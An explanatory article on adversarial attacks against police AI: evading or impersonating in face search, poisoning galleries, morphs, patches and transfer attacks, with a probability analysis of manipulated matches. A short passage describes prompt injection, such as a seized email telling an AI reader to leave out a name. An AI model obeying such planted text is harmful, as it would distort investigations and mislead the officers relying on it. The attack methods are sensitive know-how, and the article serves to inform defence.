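# Adversarial attacks on police AI tools and how they can distort investigations

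## How police AI tools produce leads, and what counts as an attack

Police forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for faces, read number plates, pick people and vehicles out of video, sort the files on seized phones and computers, and turn recordings into written reports. The output is normally an investigative lead, which helps officers decide where to look but does not by itself prove anyone's identity. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make one of these tools produce a wrong output by altering its input. The attacker may be a suspect who wants a camera network to miss him, or someone who wants police to suspect another person.

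*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center, traces the weakness to how models learn. They extract patterns from a large set of examples, and those patterns work well on inputs that resemble the examples but can easily fail on others. A training set for stop signs can include signs in sun, in shade and at odd angles, but it can't include every possible arrangement of tape on a sign. An attacker can therefore look for an arrangement that fools the model while human drivers can still read the word. The Belfer Center calls this easy, which may be true for a stop sign but not necessarily for a police camera across a street, with an officer checking the result.

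### Searching for a face

Suppose a doorbell camera records a burglar, and an officer saves a frame that shows the burglar's face. That frame is the probe image. In the United States, an officer or analyst may shape the search before the facial recognition software runs by picking the frame, editing it and choosing the database, according to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Facial Recognition Primer*.

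The software finds the face, crops away the background and standardises what remains. A neural network called the feature extractor then converts the face into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it (police documents often call this a template). *SoK*, a survey by Wenger, Shan and colleagues of tools for defeating face recognition, explains that developers train the extractor on millions of labelled faces until embeddings of the same person lie close together and those of different people lie far apart. This training takes a great deal of data and money, so many agencies buy or license an extractor from a technology company.

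The system holds an embedding for every photograph in the gallery, the set of identified pictures. It gives each photograph a similarity score based on how close its embedding is to the probe's. Systems can also disregard scores below a threshold, which POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes as a value between 0 and 1. The most similar gallery photographs form the candidate list. If the burglar has no photograph in the gallery, every name on the list is wrong, and a larger gallery makes a convincing lookalike more likely.

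In Britain a trained operator looks through the list and decides whether any face matches. An investigating officer then reviews that judgement and should look for corroboration before acting. The British government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the national system classes search results as intelligence, not evidence. It also reports that over 99% of searches returned the right person when that person was in the gallery.

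The human steps are less reliable. Some less experienced British investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match, according to *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a press release from the police inspectorate, HMICFRS. New York's policy requires peer review and a supervisor's approval. Yet *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*, Biometric Update's trade-press account of a watchdog report, says that about 33% of Intelligence Division searches in 2024 and 2025 had no recorded supervisory review, though the watchdog found the written requirement ambiguous.

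The burglar controls only how his face looks when the camera records it. He can cover it, put makeup on it or wear a printed pattern near it. He has no access to the extractor, and Wenger and colleagues list government databases and surveillance cameras among the image sources people control least. People have moderate control over the photographs they post of themselves. Private search companies such as Clearview AI build galleries from social media, so somebody who alters a picture before posting it may alter a gallery.

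A third party has a better opportunity to attack. Police collect footage from phones, dashcams and doorbells, and whoever hands over a file could have altered any part of it first. An altered image can also affect later searches. Wenger and colleagues note that operators often add probe images to the gallery after an identification, as US Customs and Border Protection does with pictures of foreign travellers.

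They also caution that designers of tools against face recognition generally assume an operator who scans huge numbers of people without looking for anyone in particular. But a detective on a serious case has a specific person to find, and can turn to witnesses, phone records and other cameras when the face search fails.

Police forces vary widely in how often they run these searches. British police and other agencies make more than 300,000 requests a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, though several forces made fewer than a thousand in the year to March 2026. British searches use a national collection of custody photographs, which the government puts at about 19 million and POST at over 16.5 million. The New York Police Department's face-search section ran about 26,000 analyses in 2025. Detroit's police ran nine,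 one of which produced a lead, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The city had tightened its rules after lawsuits over misidentification.

Live face recognition applies the same comparison to people walking past a camera. The gallery is a watchlist that police draw up for the operation. According to the British government's guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the system sends an alert with both pictures to nearby officers, who compare them and decide whether to approach. According to POST, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it in March 2026. A smaller number of forces also use a phone app that checks a photograph of someone who cannot or will not give a name.

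The match threshold that police choose affects both accuracy and vulnerability to attack. A low threshold produces more alerts, including more for innocent people, while a high one misses more wanted people. A high threshold also makes it easier for an attacker to hide and harder to pose as someone else. British police chiefs raised the threshold on the national database after tests found more false matches for some demographic groups. This also reduced successful matches, and they lowered the threshold again in November 2024 after users complained.

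### Following cars and people through video

A number-plate reader photographs a passing vehicle, finds the plate in the picture, converts the characters to text and stores the reading with a time and place. Police can search these records later, or have the system alert them when a reading matches a plate on a list. Many readers also record other details of the vehicle. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026), an NPR report on the American company Flock Safety, lists make, model, colour and alterations to the car among the stored details. Flock says more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its systems, and DeFlock, a group that campaigns against the cameras, counts more than 130,000 AI-powered readers from all manufacturers on American streets.

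The driver controls the plate and the car's appearance, but not the camera's position or the stored history. A single misreading leaves the records of his other journeys in the database.

Software that follows people works similarly. A detector marks each person in each frame, and a tracker links the marks across frames into a path. To find the same person on another camera, the system may compare embeddings of clothing and build, or of the face if the picture is good enough. It stores the results as records, so an investigator can search for a red jacket near a station between two and three o'clock instead of watching an hour of footage. A person on the street controls his clothing, his posture and anything he carries. The most serious failure is a missed detection, because it leaves no path to follow and no record to search, and only a human who watches the footage will find the person.

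Vendors are also selling alerts on live video. In April, Axon (2026), the American company that makes many police body cameras, announced a product that flags activity in live feeds. An operator then uses nearby cameras to verify each alert.

### Sorting the files on a seized device

An examiner who copies the contents of a phone may face hundreds of thousands of files. Software narrows them down in two main ways. It can compute a hash, a short code derived from a file, and compare it with the hashes of known illegal material. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little when someone slightly alters the image, so it can also find resized or recompressed copies. Software can also use a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to find relevant pictures that nobody has catalogued. The classifier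 scores each file for weapons, drugs, nudity or whatever the case concerns, and the examiner reviews the highest-scoring files first.

A suspect has more control over the files on a seized device than over what any camera records. Police control the data only from the point when they copy it. Until the seizure, the suspect could edit, rename, re-encode or add any file on the device, and people who sent him messages could also put files there, with or without his knowledge.

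The effect of a low score depends on how far down the list anyone looks. *Police forces overwhelmed and ineffective when it comes to digital forensics*, an older HMICFRS report, found more than 25,000 devices waiting for examination. With that kind of backlog, a person may never open a file near the bottom, whatever the written procedure says.

### Summaries and draft reports

Language models, which produce text in response to text, enter the investigation later and work directly on the written record. Axon says that with Draft One, its report-writing product, the body camera uploads its audio, software transcribes it, and a model turns the transcript into a draft narrative within five minutes of the incident's end. The company now claims 600 American police departments as users and 600,000 reports, according to *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*, an article on the Turkish technology site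 DonanımHaber. Axon's newer product, Assistant, helps officers research a case or write an alert for a wanted person.

The suspect, a witness, a bystander and a television in the next room all contribute to the transcript if they are within range of the microphone. When a model summarises a case file, its input comes from the people who wrote the emails, chats and documents in the file, and some of them may have written with the expectation that a model would read their text.

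### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone designs to make a model give a wrong output. It may be a file with altered pixels or a physical object. A patch is a visible pattern, printed, worn or displayed on a screen, that is meant to cause such an error when a camera captures it.

Evasion, which face recognition researchers also call dodging, stops a system from detecting or matching its target. Impersonation makes the system match one person to a specific other person. Impersonation is more constrained because the impersonator's embedding has to be close to that specific person's, while an evader's embedding can be anywhere far enough from those of his own gallery photographs.

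Poisoning corrupts the data that a system learns from or searches, not the probe. The Belfer Center uses the term for attacks on how a model is made, including hidden backdoors that an attacker can trigger later. With police tools, the gallery deserves as much attention as the model, because a false photograph filed under a real name can spoil searches even if nobody tampers with the model.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models. A model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so it may follow an instruction that someone has placed in the material. A crude attempt would be an instruction in a seized email for any AI reader to leave out a certain name.

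What an attacker can do depends largely on how much he knows about the model. In a white-box attack, he knows everything about it, including its internal numbers, and can calculate which small change to the input will move the output furthest. In a black-box attack, he lacks this knowledge. He may be able to submit pictures and study the results, or he may be guessing. Police systems are black boxes to most outsiders, so attackers usually prepare the attack on a surrogate, a model they do have, in the hope that it will transfer, meaning that it will also work on the police model.

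Experimenters report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the wrong output the attacker wanted under stated conditions. A high rate on a white-box model is weak evidence about a police system unless someone has shown that the attack transfers to that system. Similarly, a defence that stops standard attacks may fail against an adaptive attack, whose designer knows the defence and plans around it.

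### What an attacker might want

The obvious aim of an attack is to hide someone. A wanted man might wear a pattern that keeps his match score below the threshold as he walks past a live camera. In a search after the event, hiding him can also put innocent people at risk. When the right photograph drops off the candidate list, the next most similar faces move up, and the operator may be choosing among people who are all innocent.

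Other attackers want to implicate someone. A man with a grudge against a neighbour could send police a video with small pixel changes that move the offender's face embedding closer to that of the neighbour's custody photograph.

An attacker can also flood police with false alerts. The Belfer Center gives the example of a security system that reports stray cats as intruders until its owners switch it off, after which a real intruder can walk in. Similarly, officers who have answered twenty false number-plate alerts in a week may ignore the next one.

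Discrediting true evidence probably requires less technical success than any other kind of attack. A suspect could store doctored copies of a genuine recording beside the original on his phone. If tamper-detection software flags several of the copies, his lawyer can ask why a court should trust anything from that phone.

### Errors, fakes and edited probes

Most wrong outputs occur without an attack. Anderson cites a 2024 analysis in which a California police department found misread plates in 71% of the alerts it had received from Flock. Officers in Lafayette who tested Form One, an Axon tool that fills in forms from body-camera footage, complained that it often got names and plates wrong, and one said a 30-second form now took three minutes. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse AI-assisted police reports as evidence because, according to DonanımHaber, such reports have confused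 witness names and placed officers at scenes they never attended.

A wrong name looks the same whether chance or an attacker produced it, but measured error rates are a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed. In British tests, the live facial recognition algorithm that police in London and South Wales use had an 89% chance of picking out a person on the watchlist. That figure is useful for ordinary passers-by, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum performance against someone who has searched for the conditions in which the system fails.

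Faked evidence is meant to deceive people rather than software. A face search may work perfectly on a fabricated video that persuades a detective, returning the correct name for someone who was never at the scene. Copied number plates also belong in this category, because the plate reader gets every character right and the record is still false. A single file can be designed to deceive both the software and the detective.

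Damaging or blocking a camera is a cruder method. NPR found that vandals have damaged Flock cameras in at least 36 American states, and a man in Minnesota blocks one with a sign taped to a roof rake. These acts deprive police of data but don't feed the system false information.

Police also alter probe images. The New York department's face-search products include a paintbrush feature that goes beyond what its current policy permits. Such edits can shift an image's embedding just as an attacker's changes can, but the officer wants a correct match, and the department can stop the practice by enforcing its own rules.

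## What calculation shows about a manipulated match

A face search ranks people by arithmetic on embeddings, so an attacker's goal can be stated exactly. It is also possible to calculate how strong the evidence from a match still is if some of the pictures police receive are manipulated. The results depend heavily on how often attacks are assumed to happen and succeed.

### The attack as an optimisation

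To a computer, the original picture x is a long list of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. The attacker adds a change δ, a list of the same length, so police receive x + δ. The feature extractor f turns x into an embedding, f(x). The gallery contains a photograph s of the person who is really in the picture and a photograph t of somebody the attacker wants police to find instead. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b, written cos(a, b), is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

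For evasion, the attacker looks for the δ that will

minimise cos(f(x + δ), f(s)), with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every j

and for impersonation he looks for the δ that will

maximise cos(f(x + δ), f(t)), with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every j.

Here δⱼ is the change to the j-th number in the picture, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows. A small ε keeps the picture looking normal to a person. With a patch, the limit is on area, so the attacker can change the pixels inside the patch by any amount but can't change any outside it.

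*Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual white-box loop, which repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that helps the attack and trims any change that exceeds the limit. In a black-box attack, the loop runs on one surrogate model or several at once. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) adds up the cosine similarities from several face recognition networks and minimises the total. A change that fools only one network has little effect on the total, so the method favours weaknesses that the networks share.

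An image that impersonates one person does not always evade a match to another. Suppose the match threshold is 0.5, and the gallery embeddings of an offender and his neighbour have a similarity of 0.1. An embedding exactly halfway between them has a similarity of about 0.74 to each, so it matches both men. Zhou and colleagues found that most altered images that achieved impersonation on an unseen model failed to dodge, meaning that they still matched the attacker. Combining the two objectives helps, but they conflict. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (Claudel, Guo and Xing, 2026), a study supported by Bedfordshire Police, uses a "pull" term towards t and a "push" term away from s. The push term stops acting once the picture is far enough from the true person, which leaves the rest of the optimisation to the pull term.

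### Why a list of twenty names misdirects

In 2020, the FBI's face search returned between 2 and 50 candidates, with a default of 20, according to Finklea, Harris and colleagues' report for the US Congress, *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. The length of the list and the match threshold are set separately. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), a test for British police, calls them R and T. When T = 0, there is no threshold, and the software returns R candidates however poor the resemblance. Grother, who tests face recognition at the American standards institute NIST, illustrates this on a slide with a list of eight candidates whose scores run from 3.142 down to 0.016. A threshold of 3.0 would leave only the first.

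Suppose the burglar from the doorbell video would normally come first on a list of twenty. He drops off the list once twenty innocent people score higher than he does, even if his own score is still well above zero. The officer still receives twenty names, all of them wrong, so by evading the search he also misdirects the police.

A bigger gallery makes it easier for him to drop off the list, because it contains more lookalikes. They raise the twentieth-best score among innocent people, so his own score doesn't have to fall as far. A longer list makes dropping off harder, but it also means someone has to review more innocent faces. The National Physical Laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 candidates for searches after an event, though it noted that real lists may be shorter.

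A successful impersonation puts the chosen victim near the top of the list of matches, but the true person may stay on the list. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) warns people who want to protect their photographs that someone could recover their identity by checking the two closest matches. Investigators therefore have reason to look past the first match.

A score threshold would let the software return an empty list, which is more accurate after an evasion. But NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the search often ranked the right person first with a score too low to separate true matches from false ones. A threshold strict enough to prevent misdirection would discard many of those correct leads.

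### How much one match is worth

In this example, with illustrative figures, a detective has a picture of an offender who is equally likely to be any of 10,000 people. One of them is a man whose photograph is in the gallery, so before any search there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that he is the offender. The algorithm matches a picture of him to his gallery photograph 95% of the time. It matches a picture of somebody else to that photograph 1 time in 100,000.

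If ten million pictures arrived in these circumstances, about 1,000 would show this man, and 950 of those would match. The other 9,999,000 would show other people, and about 100 of those would match by accident. So 950 of the 1,050 matches would be right, and the probability that a matching picture shows him is about 90%.

Now suppose that someone has manipulated 1 in every 1,000 of the pictures of other people to match this man, and that 60% of these attacks work. That adds about 6,000 false matches. Only 950 of the 7,050 matches are now correct, so the probability that a match is correct falls to about 13%. The algorithm has not changed, and its false match rate in a test on unmanipulated pictures would still be 1 in 100,000.

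In symbols, let p be the prior probability, h the true match rate, q the false match rate on honest pictures, a the share of crafted pictures among those of other people, and w the share of attacks that work. Then

P(him, given a match) = p·h ÷ [p·h + (1 − p)·((1 − a)·q + a·w)].

With a = 0 this is the ordinary calculation. With a = 1 in 1,000, the term a·w is sixty times as large as q and outweighs every other term. In *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) use the same kind of mixture for systems that check faces and fingerprints. They define a global false acceptance rate over a population that contains both impostors who present their own face or finger and impostors who present a fake.

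The assumption that 1 in 1,000 pictures is crafted to match this one man is severe. Each crafted picture in the example has one victim, so at most 1,000 people could face such a rate at once. For a person chosen at random from a gallery of 19 million, the share must be far smaller on average, and the 90% figure would barely change. The low figure is more realistic for somebody who has an enemy, when that enemy supplied the footage. An investigator therefore needs to know where a picture came from before deciding how much weight to give a match on it.

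### A second algorithm

The obvious precaution is to run the picture through a second algorithm. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first on unmanipulated pictures. If the two algorithms' errors were independent, a second match would multiply the odds by 95,000 (0.95 divided by 1 in 100,000), raising the probability from 13% to over 99.99%.

But suppose that 30% of the attacks that fooled the first algorithm also fool the second. Of the 6,000 crafted pictures that matched, 1,800 match again. Of the 950 true matches, about 902 match again, and the accidental matches almost disappear. That leaves about 2,702 matches, of which 902, or about 33%, are correct.

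Both errors have the same cause, the crafted picture. If a picture of somebody else matches this man on the first algorithm, it is almost certainly crafted, since 6,000 of the 6,100 false matches are. The chance that it also matches him on the second algorithm is therefore close to 30%, not 1 in 100,000. In the table, only the share of crafted pictures varies.

| Pictures of others crafted to match this man | Probability after one match | Probability after two matches |
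|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 86% | 98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 58% | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.6% | 4.8% |

The first row is too kind to the second algorithm, because a natural lookalike may also fool both.

Whether 30% is a reasonable guess depends on the attack. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), a printed pattern developed on one model misled a second model more often than it misled the first, but *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports that some facial images consistently fail to transfer. An attacker who expects a second check can optimise against several models. *Adv-TGD* (2026), for example, prepares impersonations on three surrogate models before trying them on a model it has not used. If every attack that fooled the first algorithm also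 fooled the second, the second search would be useless, leaving the probability at about 13%.

Even when software checks different parts of the body, one fake can fool it if it merges the scores, because a very good score on one part can make up for a poor score on the other. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), a combined face and fingerprint system had a false acceptance rate of 0.001 against impostors who faked nothing. Under simulated attacks, the rate rose to 0.10 with only a fake face and about 0.70 with only a fake fingerprint. Simulations of this kind can overstate the risk, because a common method assumes that fakes score as well as the genuine person. Biggio and colleagues examined real fakes and found that they rarely did. The researchers still accept that an attacker may beat a combined system by faking only one trait. A phone record or a witness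 who knows the suspect is a better second check on a manipulated picture, because altering the picture affects neither.

### Why test results don't limit an attacker

In the National Physical Laboratory's test on its main set of pictures, the right person came first in all 3,513 searches of about 180,000 photographs. If those searches were independent, a standard statistical rule would put the true failure rate below roughly 1 in 1,200, with 95% confidence. They were not fully independent, since they used pictures of only 401 people. The larger problem is that this limit applies only to more pictures of the same kind, which were custody-style portraits, phone and camera photographs and selfies. It doesn't cover an attacker who searches for failures. A kind of failure too rare to appear in a test of several thousand pictures may still be easy to find using the calculation above.

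Biometrics researchers have long distinguished a system's false acceptance rate from the rate at which it accepts attacks. *Theoretical framework for constructing matching algorithms in biometric authentication systems* (2009) explains that the false acceptance rate measures security against a "zero-effort" impostor, who presents his own face or finger. An attacker can succeed more often than that rate by finding a "wolf", an input that resembles many stored records. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2024), which are certification rules for login and identity products, list the two rates separately.

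Testing a defence against attacks is better, provided the tests include adaptive attacks built after the defence is complete, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) advises. Some defences disrupt the calculation an attacker uses to decide which way to change each pixel, which makes standard attacks fail, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The damaging inputs may still exist, though, and an attacker who understands how the defence works can look for them using another method.

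In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and the team concluded that this kind of testing can't be automated. If a vendor tests a police tool with only a fixed set of attacks, a pass therefore doesn't show that the tool can withstand others.

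The pattern has repeated with language models. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one team that bypassed 12 defences and another that bypassed all eight it tried. Training a model on adversarial examples helps, but Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) note in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* that such models remain vulnerable to attacks that work by other mechanisms. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that meaningful robustness has come only from training that keeps generating new attacks against the model as it learns, and only against the kinds of attack used in that training.

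Average success rates can mislead too. Suppose two attacks each have a 50% success rate but fail on different pictures. An attacker who can check the result before acting will always have one that works. *Obfuscated Gradients* therefore recommends scoring each picture by the attack that works best on it.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues that there is no justification for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. That seems too strong for police work. Most burglars probably know nothing about the software, and an outsider who sends in one video gets no score back and no second try. Adaptive tests show what a capable attacker could do. Such attackers may be rare, but a police force can't tell how rare from its ordinary error rates.

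### The missing number

In the table, changing only the share of crafted pictures lowers the value of a single match from 90% to 1.6%. No formula gives that share, and counting discovered attacks would underestimate it, because a successful impersonation looks like any other match in the case file. Re-examining old probe images with detection software would miss any crafted pictures the software can't recognise. In 2020, Finklea and colleagues wrote that nobody knew even how often American law enforcement used face recognition at each stage of a criminal case.

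The success rate w also has to come from experiments. The prior comes from the rest of the investigation. If other evidence had already narrowed the pool from 10,000 people to ten, the same match, at the same attack rate of 1 in 1,000, would give a probability of over 99%.

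## Laboratory attacks on face search using altered image files

Someone who controls an image file can change any pixel and test the result on his own computer before anyone else sees it. The file might be a photograph he posts online, a portrait he submits for a passport, or a video he gives to police. Researchers have mostly studied posted photographs because they want to help people avoid face recognition, but the same methods can alter a probe image.

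Many of these experiments test one-to-one comparison, where software decides whether two pictures show the same person, as when a traveller presents a passport. The attack succeeds if it pushes the similarity score across a threshold. Police mostly search a gallery, where a score matters only relative to the others. An evader who scores below the threshold might still rank in the top twenty of a search, and an impersonator who passes it might rank behind hundreds of innocent lookalikes.

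### Preparing an attack on an unseen model

An attacker who doesn't have the police model first collects surrogate models, which is easy because many face recognition models are open source. The attacker then runs the white-box loop on all of them at once, looking for small pixel changes that fool every one.

If the attacker runs the loop for too many rounds, the changes start to exploit quirks of the surrogates that the police model doesn't share. Researchers reduce this problem by randomly resizing, shifting or blurring the picture in each round, so that the attack can't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*). More varied surrogates also help. Kilany and Mahfouz describe training a surrogate from several different starting points and saving copies along the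 way, which gives the attacker a set of models to optimise against.

The attacker can then test the finished picture on a model he left out of the optimisation. Success there is a good sign, but the police model may respond differently. *Adv-TGD* reports that an older impersonation attack, TI-DIM, succeeded 13% to 14% of the time against one research model, FaceNet, and 60% to 64% against another, IRSE50. Even unaltered photographs counted as successes in 0.8% to 13.6% of cases, depending on the model and the collection of pictures, so an attack's success rate needs comparing with that baseline.

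### Evasion in a gallery search

In *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*, Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to a police search. Their software takes one photograph of a person and generates eight synthetic portraits with different expressions, lighting and poses. It then computes a single pattern of small pixel changes, a "cloak", that moves the embeddings of all eight portraits away from the person's real one. The person can add the same cloak to any later photograph.

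The test used altered probe images of 500 people. For each search, the gallery held up to 19 other pictures of the person and 10,000 pictures of other people. The researchers made the alterations, called cloaks, using one surrogate model at a time and tested them on six recognition models. On average, no picture of the right person ranked first in 85% to 88% of searches, depending on the surrogate, and none ranked in the top five in 79% to 83%. Some of these averages include the surrogate, but excluding it changes them by only about one percentage point. With a different set of 500 people and a gallery of about 13,000 other pictures, the rates were about 81% and 75%.

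It is unclear whether the cloak would work better or worse against police. A list of twenty names would include some of the people missing from a list of five. But a national gallery contains many more lookalikes who could rank above the right person, and it may hold only one or two photographs of him instead of 19.

The method's lead over older ones also depends on larger changes around the eyes, nose and mouth. It kept the right person out of first place in 85.8% of searches with these changes and 76.6% without them, slightly below the best older method's rate of roughly 79%. The larger changes may be easier to see, although the researchers judged the overall picture quality comparable to that of rival methods.

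Yahn and colleagues' definition of success is worrying for investigations because the altered picture has to resemble somebody else's gallery photograph more than any photograph of the real person. In *Face De-Identification*, a survey of methods for hiding identity, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) set a stricter standard, under which the altered face should match nobody, so that the software doesn't mistake its owner for another person. No alteration can meet that standard in a search without a score threshold, so someone who cloaks a photograph purely for privacy could make a stranger the top candidate if police later use that photograph as a probe.

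### Cropping, resizing and compression

Croft and colleagues used one-to-one comparison to test how much an attack depends on the face detector, the software that finds and crops the face. They gave the attacker the exact recognition model but not always the right detector. They applied three evasion attacks to 3,000 high-resolution photographs of 300 people and processed the results with seven detectors.

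Almost every attack worked when the attacker had prepared it for the right face detector, but with the wrong one, the success rate fell to 22% in the worst case. The LowKey attack, when prepared for one common detector, still succeeded at least 94% of the time with five of the other six and 66% of the time with the sixth. Detectors crop faces differently, and the researchers found that the recognition model relies on different parts of the face depending on the crop, so a pattern designed for one crop may be wrong for another.

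Their main results probably overstate how well the attacks work, because the software reused the face crop from the original photograph. A real system would look for the face again in the altered picture. When Croft and colleagues did this, the pixel changes shifted the crop slightly, and two of the three attacks became noticeably weaker even though the detector was the same. On the other hand, their match threshold was loose enough to accept 5% of pairs of different people as matches, and a stricter threshold would make evasion easier.

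An attacker can also prepare for an unknown crop. Optimising LowKey over several detectors and resizing methods at once raised its success in the 66% case to 90%. Police therefore can't count on their choice of detector to stop an attacker who has prepared this way.

The choice of resizing method mattered much less. Shrinking a picture blends neighbouring pixels, which can cancel out very fine changes, but these attacks were designed to allow for this. In the one exception, Croft and colleagues prepared one of the three attacks using the crudest method, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest, and the attack barely moved the embedding.

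Yahn and colleagues report that their cloaks remained effective on other models after JPEG compression, blurring, added noise and changes in brightness and contrast, although the effect varied between models. JPEG compression might be expected to remove a cloak because it discards fine detail.

Neither experiment started with the small, blurred faces common in security footage. Croft and colleagues used sharp portraits 1,024 pixels wide and compared different ways of shrinking them. At low resolution the attacker has fewer pixels to alter, which probably hinders impersonation most, because the altered image has to produce an embedding close to one particular person's. Evasion may need little alteration, since a poor picture of the right person already gets a lower match score.

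### Evasion and impersonation with a pasted patch

The study by Claudel and colleagues uses a visible patch instead of faint changes across the whole picture. Older methods have to run a new optimisation for each victim. The researchers instead train a network once, and it can then immediately produce a patch from a picture of the attacker and a picture of the intended victim.

The evasion experiments used pictures of whole pedestrians, although the title refers to facial re-identification. The task was to search for the same person in images from other cameras. The search was small, with 750 people in the test set of the main collection, Market-1501. The researchers prepared the patches on a model called OSNet and then tried them on ResNet-50, which they had not used in preparing them. They scored the results by mean average precision, which is 100% when every picture of the right person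 ranks above every picture of anyone else.

| Patch | Precision, OSNet (known) | Precision, ResNet-50 (unseen) | Right person ranked first, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 72% | 97% |
| Random pattern | 75% | 68% | 96% |
| Adversarial pattern | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5% |
| Natural-looking adversarial pattern | 5% | 43% | 87% |

The plain adversarial pattern made the search fail on both models. Covering part of the picture was not enough to cause this, because a random pattern did not have the same effect. The plain pattern is conspicuous, however, and the natural-looking version, which a person would be less likely to notice, transferred badly. ResNet-50 still put the right person first 87% of the time. Making the patch three times smaller also weakened the attack, raising precision from 0.3% to 60%.

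Both models were trained on the same pedestrian images, which probably helped the patch transfer. A commercial system trained on a vendor's private data would be a harder target. The researchers also pasted the patches into the image files, so the results are weak evidence of how well a printed pattern would work when worn.

An impersonation test on faces used one-to-one comparison. The adversarial patch raised the attacker's similarity to the victim above the threshold in 27% of attempts on FaceNet and 54% on ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 result is less impressive than it looks, because the attacker and victim had an average similarity of 0.66 on that model even without a patch.

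On FaceNet, the patch raised the average similarity to the victim from 0.18 to 0.48, but similarity to the attacker's own pictures only fell from 0.75 to 0.69. If both people were in a police gallery, the attacker would usually rank above the victim. The one-to-one test counts some of these attempts as successes because it leaves out the attacker's score. The victim might still appear further down the candidate list, which is a problem if an officer has some other reason to suspect the victim.

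### Poisoning the gallery

Fawkes and LowKey, two privacy tools from the early 2020s, alter photographs that a search company might collect. As Wenger and colleagues describe it, a person runs his pictures through the tool before posting them. A company copies the altered pictures and files them under his name, but their embeddings are far from that of his real face. When a street camera later captures his real face, the search finds no nearby record under his name.

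Fawkes is designed to work against a company that trains a small classifier on the pictures it collects. The classifier then learns to associate the wrong embeddings with the person's name. LowKey is designed to work against a company that searches its gallery for the nearest embeddings, which is much closer to how police get a candidate list. With a related tool, FoggySight, many users alter their own photographs so that the embeddings cluster around one person's embedding and push that person's real pictures off the list.

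These tools work best if the gallery contains no unaltered photographs of the person. Most adults have years of unaltered pictures online, some of them on other people's accounts. When the software looks for the nearest embedding, a single unaltered picture can be enough to identify the person. The tools also can't alter custody photographs that police took.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2022) raised the more basic objection that later models can undo the protection on photographs already online. People have to alter their photographs before posting them, and can test the alterations only on models available at the time. A face search company can keep its copies, which those people can't change, and process them again with each new model it acquires.

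Wenger and colleagues, some of whom helped develop Fawkes, largely accept this. They found no existing tool that strongly protects against face recognition as it improves. An operator could also train its model on altered pictures, or remove the alterations before filing the pictures.

For the same reason, police can partly remedy an altered probe image by keeping the original file and searching again with a newer model. A suspect who evaded the first search may appear in the second. That could help in an unsolved case, but it would come too late for an innocent person police had already arrested because of the first search.

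### Morphs that match two people

Face morphing software blends portraits of two people into one realistic face. This requires no surrogate model and no knowledge of the recognition model. According to NIST, the blend retains enough of each person for a face recognition system to match it to both. Two people may therefore be able to share one passport. CADE's *NIST issues guidelines to detect fake face photos and prevent identity fraud* notes that phone apps have made morphs easier to create.

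Attackers have this opportunity when an organisation lets people submit their own portraits. *Considerations for Implementing Morph Detection in Operations* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) says that trusted photo capture greatly reduces the threat. That is reassuring for custody photographs, but police galleries can also include pictures from other agencies. The FBI's system, for example, draws on driving licence photographs from most American states, according to Wenger and colleagues.

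Suppose a woman gets an identity document with a photo that blends her face with an accomplice's, and the photo enters a face-search gallery under her name. If a camera records the accomplice committing a burglary, a search for his face may return her name. Detectives might dismiss the match as an obvious error, but they would have less reason to if the two looked alike.

NIST's *FATE MORPH* evaluation measures the underlying weakness using one-to-one comparison. It counts a morph as successful only if it matches both people, at a threshold where about 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people would match by chance. It doesn't show how high the morph would rank in a large gallery, where clean photographs of either person might score better.

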